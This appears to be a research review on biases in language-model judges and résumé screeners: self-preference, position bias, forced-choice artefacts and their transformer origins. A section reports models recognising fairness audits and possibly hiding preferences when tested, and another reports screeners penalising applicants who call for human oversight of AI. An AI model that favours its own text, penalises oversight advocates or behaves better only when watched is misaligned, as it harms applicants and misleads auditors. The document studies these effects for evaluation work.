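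A strict version of the recognition account does not easily explain family preference, because the judge did not write the text it favours. Pombal and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B was about six times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as unrelated models' code, and about nine times as likely to wrongly pass code from GPT-5, also from OpenAI. A judge may mistake a relative's text for its own, or it may share the relative's habits and blind spots.

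### Medical answers with the names hidden

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* looked for self-preference in newer models and in full-length answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The study compared where a judge placed its own answer with where the other seven judges placed the same answer:

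rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, by 1.22 places on average. The smallest bias was 0.32 places, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the comparison uses the same answer, a model that writes well does not appear biased just for ranking its own work highly. The comparison can also reveal bias in weak models. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 30.2% of the time, but still ranked it higher than the other judges did. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes the judges' own answers.

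Asking for a ranking without scoring criteria hardly changed the result (1.26 places), and revealing the models' names reduced the bias only slightly. On the 200 questions used to test the effect of names, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, a drop of about 8%. Hiding the names therefore gives little protection, since the bias appears without them.

This is compatible with the label experiment, in which a few words about authorship moved ratings considerably. The label "your own selection" marks the work as the judge's own, while a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. Names also carry reputations, which could push a ranking either way.

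The medical study also differs from the story experiment in that its judges read full prose, and they still showed the preference without labels. The preference could come from recognition or familiarity, but also from a model's standards for a good answer, which are probably the same when it writes and when it judges. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug, it may both write the claim and accept it. Comparing judges on one fixed answer can't rule this out, and the planned review by doctors was incomplete, so it isn't clear whether the judge or its critics were closer to the truth.

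### Human and machine-written résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) is the fullest test in hiring. The researchers took 2,245 real résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before chatbots were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, write a new one from the rest, which stayed unchanged. Two very small Llama models did the same, to test whether model size mattered.

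Each model then acted as the screener, comparing two summaries of the same person's career, one written by itself and one by the applicant, and picked the one it judged stronger. The researchers randomised the order of the summaries and told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human-written summaries.

Xu and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the percentage that went to the human one. It was positive for eight of the nine models, ranging from 26 to 98 points. Because a model may write better summaries than most applicants, they adjusted for measurable signs of quality, including length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé.

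After the adjustment, the five largest models still had a bias of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Among the small models, Mistral 7B had a bias of 28%, Llama 3.2 3B had 11.6% and Llama 3.2 1B had none.

This adjustment covers only the features the researchers could count. The human summaries varied far more in length than the machine-written ones, from 3 words to 1,216, and some were probably bad in ways that word counts don't measure. As a second check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where these readers preferred the human version. The preference also remained, though it was usually weaker, when the models only polished the applicant's summary, which is closer to how many people use a chatbot.

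None of this shows that the screener prefers its own text in particular. To test that, it has to choose between its own summary and another model's. The table gives the results of this test before the quality adjustment. A negative number means the screener preferred the other model's summaries.

| Screener | Against GPT-4o | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | −39 | +45 |
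| DeepSeek-V3 | +28 | – | +69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.6 | −6.7 | – |

All three screeners preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries, which suggests that those summaries were better, or at least that models tend to prefer them. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries by 12 and 15.5 points. GPT-4o still leaned towards DeepSeek-V3's and showed no strong preference for its own over Llama's, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used human readers' judgments as the standard of quality, no model significantly preferred its own summaries to another model's, although the samples were small.

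GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones and preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, so it would presumably also have preferred DeepSeek-V3's to the human ones. Much of the 67% to 82% may therefore reflect a general preference for machine-polished prose, with a smaller additional self-preference in some models.

The same doubt applies to the hiring simulation, which Xu and colleagues ran 30 times for each of 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the screener's, and the screener picked four finalists from the ten entries. Averaged over three screeners, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade. If 60% is a ratio of the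 two chances, machine-written résumés took about 2.5 of the four places instead of 2.

Xu and colleagues describe this as the advantage of using the same model as the employer. But the pools contained no résumés from other models, so applicants who used a different chatbot might have done nearly as well. Only applicants who wrote their own summaries were clearly at a disadvantage.

Laurito and colleagues (2025), writing in *PNAS*, found a similar preference outside hiring. When models chose between products, academic papers and films, they tended to pick the option that another model had described. These models were choosing the thing described, whereas the résumé screeners were asked to compare the writing. A preference for machine-written text could therefore affect decisions that are not supposed to depend on the writing.

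### Two ways to reduce the preference for machine-written summaries

Xu and colleagues tried two fixes on their screeners. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumé, and to focus only on the quality of the content. The second was a majority vote among the screener and the two smallest Llama models.

| Bias towards its own summary over the human one | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
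|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Panel with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues designed both fixes to weaken self-recognition. But the instruction mentions humans and AI, not the screener's own text. A general preference for machine-written text explains the instruction's success, which was large only for Llama, at least as well as self-recognition does.

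The panel's success is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the two small models voted at random. If the large model votes for its own summary, it wins unless both small models vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If p is the large model's chance of voting for its own summary, the panel chooses that summary with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The bias is twice this probability minus 1, so it falls to exactly half its original value. Two coin tosses would therefore cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%. The actual panel reduced it somewhat further, to 30%. But coin tosses would also halve the screener's ability to pick the better summary, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether the panel still recognised good summaries.

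### Applicants who are cautious about AI

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that screeners also respond to what applicants say about AI. A model rewrote the self-introductions in 566 résumés so that the same applicant either trusted AI, used it pragmatically, didn't mention it, or stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. Seven screeners compared the versions in pairs.

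All seven screeners preferred the trusting version to the cautious one. The trusting version's lead (wins minus losses, as a share of comparisons) ranged from 42% for Claude 3 Haiku to 81% for GPT-4o. All seven also preferred the version that never mentioned AI to the cautious one, by 6% to 62%. Open enthusiasm was not always an advantage, since Gemini 3 Flash preferred the pragmatic version to the trusting one by 34%.

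This effect differs from self-preference because a model had rewritten all four versions, so the screener had no human prose to mark down. The versions differed in the opinion the applicant expressed. An applicant could have a chatbot write the whole résumé and still lose out by asking for human oversight. An employer might reasonably care about attitudes to AI for some jobs, but Mao and colleagues also found that screeners favoured résumés that mentioned AI for jobs such as chef and fitness instructor. In their more realistic comparisons between different candidates, differences in qualifications limited the effect.

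## The order of the candidates and the form of the question

Whoever writes the prompt decides where each applicant or chatbot answer appears in it, whereas length, dialect and authorship are features of the text itself. A preference for one position is therefore never a judgment about quality. This bias is also easy to test for, because shuffling the items doesn't change their quality.

Most of the early evidence of order bias came from models judging answers, because most hiring audits show the model one résumé at a time. The bias also appears in hiring when a prompt contains two résumés.

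### Fifteen judges and two orders

Zheng and colleagues found that most early judges favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen judges more thoroughly in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts on answers to MT-Bench questions and DevBench software-development tasks. Each judge compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer, once in each order.

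They first checked that the verdicts weren't random. When they sent the same prompt three times, the best judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time. They then measured how often a judge kept its verdict after the swap, and which position it leaned towards when it didn't. Their formula for the lean is complicated, but for pairs it reduces to

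lean = (r − p) / n

where n is the number of pairs, r counts the pairs in which the changed verdicts favoured the second position, and p counts those in which they favoured the first. This is the net bias of a paired audit, (b − c)/N, with the sign reversed.

The table gives results for five of the judges, with the lean in percentage points. A positive number is a lean towards the second answer.

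| Judge | Same verdict, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Same verdict, DevBench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | +2 | 83% | −13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +1 | 76% | +22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −5 | 89% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −12 | 80% | −12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +18 | 23% | +75 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 24% of pairs, towards the first answer in about 18% and towards the second in about 6%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in roughly three quarters of all pairs. GPT-4 showed almost no position bias on one benchmark but favoured the first answer on the other, so a correction developed on one task may not work on another. The question format also differed, since judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench.

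Shi and colleagues found that position bias depended little on the length of the question and answers, and much more on the gap in quality between the two answers. Judges were consistent when one answer was clearly better and chose by position when the answers were close in quality.

Part of that relationship comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They inferred it from the judges' verdicts and counted each changed verdict as half a win for each answer. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore make every pair look evenly matched. If a judge is consistent on 60% of the pairs, the win rate can't be more than 30 percentage points from 50%, however different the answers are.

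Better evidence comes from comparing easy and hard benchmarks. Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdicts of 21 judges. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were more consistent there than on MT-Bench. Position seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which item is better, and that depends on the judge as well as the items.

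Judges are less consistent when they compare more answers. Shi and colleagues had four judges choose the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in all three arrangements 67% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%. Some decline is inevitable, because a judge guessing at random would be consistent on half of the pairs but only a ninth of the triples.

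### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

Developers often check a judge by asking it the same question again, but this doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the 16 judges they tested for it, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and the second-strongest position bias.

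Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons the first answer wins. The bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If there are no ties, 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time.

Ties can distort this measure because neither answer wins when a judge declares one, so the first answer's share falls below half even if order has no effect. This may have inflated some of the smaller figures. If Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 0.057 came entirely from order, the model would change at least 11.4% of its verdicts when the order changed, but in a separate run it changed only 7.7%. Qwen would have to declare ties in 38% of comparisons for ties alone to explain its figure.

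Position bias was very small in some judges, at 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was larger in other recent models, at 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better with it on.

Small, cheap judges can be much less consistent when the order changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found contradictory verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Random guessing would give contradictory verdicts on half of the pairs, or on two thirds if ties were as likely as either answer. Llama's verdicts were less consistent than that, as we would expect from a judge that picks answers by their position.

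Results for the same judge can also vary between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but its bias in Norman and colleagues' much larger sample was only 0.047.

### The first CV in the prompt

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had language models compare CVs in pairs, as researchers have them do with answers. Language models wrote 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 occupations. Each of 22 models then read a job description and two CVs for that occupation, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and chose the better candidate. Rozado repeated every comparison with the names swapped, for a total of 30,800 requests.

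The models chose the woman in 56.9% of comparisons, and all 22 had a statistically significant preference for women. They had a stronger preference for whichever candidate came first. The table compares the effect of order with the effects of the other cues Rozado tested.

| Cue | Candidate the models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the prompt | The first | 63.5% |
| Name and a stated gender | The woman | 58.9% |
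| Name only | The woman | 56.9% |
| Pronouns after the name | The one with pronouns | 53.0% |
| Neutral label | "Candidate A" | 52.3% |

Twenty-one of the models significantly favoured the first candidate. The exception, an early Gemini reasoning model, favoured the second. If the effects of position and gender simply add up, being listed first would help an applicant more than having a woman's name. A woman listed first would be chosen over a man listed second about 70% of the time, and a man listed first would be chosen over a woman listed second about 57% of the time.

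Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10. The models rated women's CVs 0.09 standard deviations higher, which Rozado calls negligible, and no single model had a significant gap. Some of the contrast with the side-by-side result is arithmetic, because if every small difference in rating had to produce a winner, a gap of 0.09 would give women roughly 52 to 54% of the wins. The side-by-side format made a small preference easier to see and may also have strengthened it a little.

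The CVs were closely matched because language models had written them all from similar prompts. That probably made both preferences larger than they would be among ordinary applicants. Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched too.

### The last résumé in the prompt

Later models can have the opposite preference. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which of two versions was stronger. The models could choose either résumé or declare a tie.

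All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the two models were then more likely to pick the weaker résumé, though some of those verdicts may have been ties. When the models chose from four résumés, they were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

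It isn't clear why the direction reversed, because the two studies used different models and résumés, and only Roy and colleagues deliberately made one candidate better. But the direction can also reverse within a single judge, as it did for GPT-4 between MT-Bench and DevBench. Applicants therefore can't reliably exploit the bias, and employers can't correct it by assuming that the first candidate always has the advantage.

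Roy and colleagues also compared formats that avoid the problem by showing the model only one résumé. A score from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, followed by a five-point scale and then a yes-or-no decision. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Scores need calibrating for each model, though, because the cutoff that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A score of 60 could therefore mean a pass from one model and a fail from another.

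### Separating the place from the letter

Prompts often label items with letters, so an apparent preference for the first item may partly be a preference for its label, as it was for Claude-v1. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) separated the two effects in long lists of résumés.

Du and Liu trained a small open model, ChatGLM3-6B, on a recruitment platform's records of which candidates recruiters had approved. Each test prompt contained a job posting and 15 résumés labelled A to O, only one of which had a recorded match with the job. They moved that résumé through all 15 places and measured how highly the model ranked it. The score was 1 if the model ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, averaged over many jobs.

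The model did very well when the matching résumé came first. When Du and Liu shuffled the letters so that the first résumé was not always "A", this advantage disappeared, and the model favoured the first position less than the others. Most of its apparent preference for the first résumé had been a preference for the letter "A".

Du and Liu then labelled the matching résumé with different letters in each position. The model did best with "A" in first position, "D" in fourth and "G" in seventh, so it had learned to associate each letter with its alphabetical position. With the letters shuffled, its average score still differed by 0.21 between the best and worst positions.

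This is one small model that Du and Liu trained for the task, and the letter matters less elsewhere. The candidates in Rozado's main experiment had names instead of letters, so the preference for the first CV can't have come from the letter "A". When Rozado used letters, the preference for "Candidate A" was much weaker than the preference for the candidate listed first. Position itself may affect a judge because of how language models encode the distance between words, and changing the labels would not alter that.

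### Names and places in the same audit

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, by Vohra and Ravikiran, measures the effects of names and position together in five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. It began as a test of a finding by Lukk (2026), who had models allocate charitable aid. Lukk's models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If that happened generally, it could explain why the results of hiring audits differ so much.

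Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 applications each from hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They submitted each application under 40 names, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names and of men's and women's names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests.

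The main ranking test contained four applications of different quality. The names rotated so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. No prompt contained the same application under several names, which disguised the purpose of the test.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three formats, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They also did not find the reversal that Lukk had found. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points in favor of White applicants.

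Coming first measurably improved an application's rank, by 0.11 positions on average, which is equivalent to one application in nine moving up a place. The effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference is well within the margin of error, so coming first mattered about as much as any name did, but not reliably more.

This advantage is much smaller than the one Rozado found. The models were newer, the applications in each group differed in quality, and ties were possible, so position was less likely to decide the outcome.

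### How much the null result rules out

An audit may find no disparity because none exists or because its methods are too weak to detect one. To test their methods, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the medical rankings and measured how much of each their analysis recovered.

| Planted disparity (rank positions) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
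| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The analysis could reliably detect a disparity of a quarter of a position, while the largest ranking penalty that Lukk reported was 0.067. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistics, so it can't show whether the prompts would bring out a bias that the models have in other settings.

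For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applications. These let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is below Lukk's figure. They disclose that they added these data after seeing the first results. In lending and medicine, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the audit could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

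The result has other limits. The audit used only names to signal race and gender, and it included only 12 applications per field. Four of the five models ran without reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning on in two models, the small rating advantage these models gave Black applicants in hiring almost vanished, but this test was exploratory.

The researchers also made an easy mistake for an audit when their schedule for one part of the study tied certain names to certain applications, and the Black names ended up on weaker ones. As a result, rewording the rating instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points relative to White applicants' scores. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. Without this comparison, the researchers would have reported discrimination that came from the design of their study.

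### Why identical candidates tie

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the more obvious test, giving the models one application under four names associated with different races. The models gave all four versions the same rank every time. They may have been unbiased, or they may have recognized the test and hidden a preference.

The ties are not good evidence for either. The models also gave equal ranks every time when all four names suggested the same race and gender and only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. The prompt allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority, and four copies of the same application qualify, so the ties can be explained without race. They also don't show how the models would choose between two similar people.

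In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording each résumé while keeping its qualifications. They added different signs of race and gender to the two versions and let models decline to choose. For software jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined in 98% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. GPT-5's rate fell to 84% for nursing jobs.

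### What happens when ties are forbidden

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied only the verdicts that a model could give. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés, most of them with activities and interests that suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Nine open-weight models compared each version with the same résumé without the activities and interests section, in both orders. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

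When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé. They also tended to prefer the résumé with the extra section, even when that section revealed nothing about background. In forced comparisons with Anglo candidates, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below regulators' 80% threshold. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed, and Chen and Xiao call it spurious.

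A forced choice can turn position bias into apparent discrimination. For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, one from group 1 and one from group 2. It detects no difference between the two applicants in each pair, but if it has to choose, it picks the one listed first 80% of the time.

| Ties | Pairs with group 1 first | Group 1 wins | Group 2 wins | Selection ratio |
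|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Any number | 0 | 0 | None: 100 ties |
| Forbidden | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Forbidden | 80 | 68 | 32 | 0.47 |
| Forbidden | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

In the third row, group 1 wins 64 of the 80 pairs in which it comes first and 4 of the other 20. If f is the share of pairs with group 1 first and q is the chance that the judge picks the first applicant, the gap between the groups' win rates is

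gap = (2f − 1)(2q − 1)

which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 here. The gap is zero if the judge has no position bias or if each group comes first equally often. With the 63.5% preference for the first CV that Rozado measured, one group would need to come first in about 71% of pairs for the ratio to fall to 80%.

If every pair appeared in both orders, the effects of position bias on the two groups would cancel, so it couldn't alone explain Chen and Xiao's 0.39. Either the order was unbalanced or something in the text also affected the models' choices. When Chen and Xiao had the models score résumés one at a time, the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Any preference was therefore too small to show up in a score, but it could still decide a forced choice.

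An artefact in an audit can be a real problem in a hiring system. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically and requires a ranking without ties, people whose surnames start with certain letters will tend to come first, and surnames are related to ethnicity. One group would then get fewer interviews even though the judge had no preference between the groups.

Forced choices can also reveal a real preference. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of their résumés, so position bias should not favour any group. Most models still chose White men least often when they had to pick, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The preference for women that Rozado found also appeared in a balanced design. It is sensible to compare verdicts with and without ties, in both orders. A preference that appears only when ties are forbidden is weak, but it will affect people if the deployed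 system forbids ties too.

Allowing ties can also keep a model from choosing the stronger candidate. In Castleman and colleagues' tests, when one résumé had a single extra relevant qualification, Llama 3.3 70B chose it only 44% to 50% of the time. Nearly all of its mistakes were refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate, and the same was true of most other models. An employer with one interview slot would have to break many ties in some other way.

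### Models that recognise an audit

A model that detects a bias test may answer more carefully than it would with real applicants. Four copies of one résumé under names of different races are an obvious test. Lukk found larger disparities when the test was disguised, as we would expect if models behave better in tests they can detect.

In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. Some models answered in their own words, and others chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias".

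| Request | Called a bias test, own words | Called a bias test, from the list |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names of different races | 89% | 100% |
| One application with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, names of the same race and gender | 5% | 74% |

The list suggested the answer. Models labelled 74% of the requests in the last row as fairness tests, even though those requests compared no demographic groups. As with forbidding ties, the format of the question produces a result that mostly disappears when the model can answer freely. A study that used only the list would greatly overestimate how often models recognise disguised audits.

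The free answers show that models easily recognise the obvious test, but they don't show how recognising it affects the models' verdicts. In every request that the models usually recognised as a test, the applications were also nearly identical, and that similarity is enough to explain the ties.

Recognition of the test is a weaker explanation for the rest of Vohra and Ravikiran's null result. The models described 2% of the disguised rankings and none of the single applications as bias tests, and no demographic effect remained significant after correction in either set. But these figures count only what the models said, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, just as judges often don't mention the labels that sway them.

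## Which causes the failures share

A judge's preferences for common names, long answers and the first résumé in a prompt could have one cause or several, and four are plausible. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, it may pick up associations and a preference for what is familiar. Human preference data and later corrective training may add biases or remove them. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, gives some positions in a text more influence than others. When a judge has little evidence of quality, its verdict may depend on whatever cue is present. Several of these causes can act at once, and the mix may differ between résumés and chatbot answers.

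### Biases that come with the base model

Swapping the later training between models can separate its effects from those of pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, the examples that teach a base model to follow requests. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have shown similar biases, whereas if pretraining caused them, the similarities should have been between models with the same base.

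The models clustered by base model more than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how well items fit their groups on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is low, though, so the groups overlap a good deal. T5 and OLMo also differ in design and size, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the base models.

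Later training still mattered. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, both base models scored close to zero, but after instruction training T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept their base's direction. Instruction training seems to have brought the bias out, while the base model largely set its direction. This partly answers a question *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had left open, whether such biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

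Reward models also inherit preferences from the pretrained models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The prompts included a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. Earlier work had found the same split between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues also found it in the base models' word probabilities, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was durable.

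The two studies show that a judge can have preferences that nobody expressed in its later training data, though neither tested the cues in question here. The clearest sign of such preferences in the judging studies is dialect prejudice, which GPT-2 already showed without any human feedback.

A preference for familiar text is the pretraining effect most likely to influence judgments of both humans and models. In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, embedding models stopped favouring White names once the Black names were equally common. Awuni and colleagues found that the predictability of text statistically accounted for much of models' preference for output from their own family, although models' recognition of their own output probably contributes to self-preference too. Familiarity does not explain every effect of wording, since some reward models score real African American English above standard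 English.

### Preference data and later corrections

Preference data best explains length bias. Singhal and colleagues traced the bias from raters' mild preference for longer answers to a chatbot that wrote twice as much. Nobody has done the same for hiring, so it remains a guess that chat models favour padded résumés for the same reason.

Corrective training seems to work on one cue at a time. The race gap in hiring reversed between GPT-3.5 and several later models, while prejudice against African American English barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If training had weakened a general tendency to judge people by their group, we would expect both to shrink. However, the two comparisons cover different models and years, and developers rarely publish which biases they trained against.

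The swapping experiment used only instruction data, so it can't settle how much preference training matters or show that pretraining has more influence than RLHF.

### Why a transformer favours some positions

A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer, a list of numbers represents each token in context, and a step called attention updates that list by mixing in the lists of other tokens. Chat models use causal masking, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model produces its verdict from the last token's list, so a token's influence depends on how much of its information reaches that list.

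*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works this out for an untrained model, whose attention spreads evenly across tokens. In the first layer, the fourth token of a four-token text draws a quarter of its new list of numbers from each of the four tokens, so no position has an advantage.

In the second layer, it again draws a quarter from each, but these lists are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the first list, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share of the result is

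¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

Token 4 appears only in the fourth list, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06. Causal masking therefore favours early text, and the effect grows with depth. In a long text, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through, after H layers, is proportional to

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, a token a tenth of the way into the sequence has 3.3 times the influence of one at the midpoint, and with four layers it has about 37 times the influence.

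Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, had already shown that masking favours early text. Masking alone would leave the end of a prompt with almost no influence, which isn't how trained models behave. The residual connection accounts for the difference. Each layer adds the result of attention to the list that was already there, so the last token keeps some of its own content through every layer. The table repeats the four-token example, with half of each new list coming from the old list and half from attention.

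| Share of the final list | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The start and end of the text now get more weight than the middle. Some models also have a positional encoding that reduces attention to distant tokens, which further favours late text.

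The half-and-half mix would not work in a deep model. After 24 layers, the share that the last token passes directly to the top would be (½)²⁴, or about one part in 17 million. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much attention changes the lists at each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used these measurements to predict each token's influence, then compared the predictions with how strongly the model's output responded to small changes in each token. The error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a share of the text's length. It was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half mix and 0.09 with the measured mix.

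Chowdhury found the same U-shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, so it does not depend on training. The trained Qwen2 still had the U-shape, and in prompts made of 300-token excerpts it also had peaks of influence at the start of each excerpt. A prompt with several résumés contains similar boundaries, so the opening lines of each résumé may have extra influence.

### From influence to verdicts

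Influence on the next word differs from a preference for a candidate. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to task performance for later work, and Chowdhury makes no claim about accuracy. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) partly links attention to performance. In the layers that retrieve information, attention to a key fact was higher when the fact was at the start or end of the prompt, and the study attributes much of the position bias in performance to this pattern.

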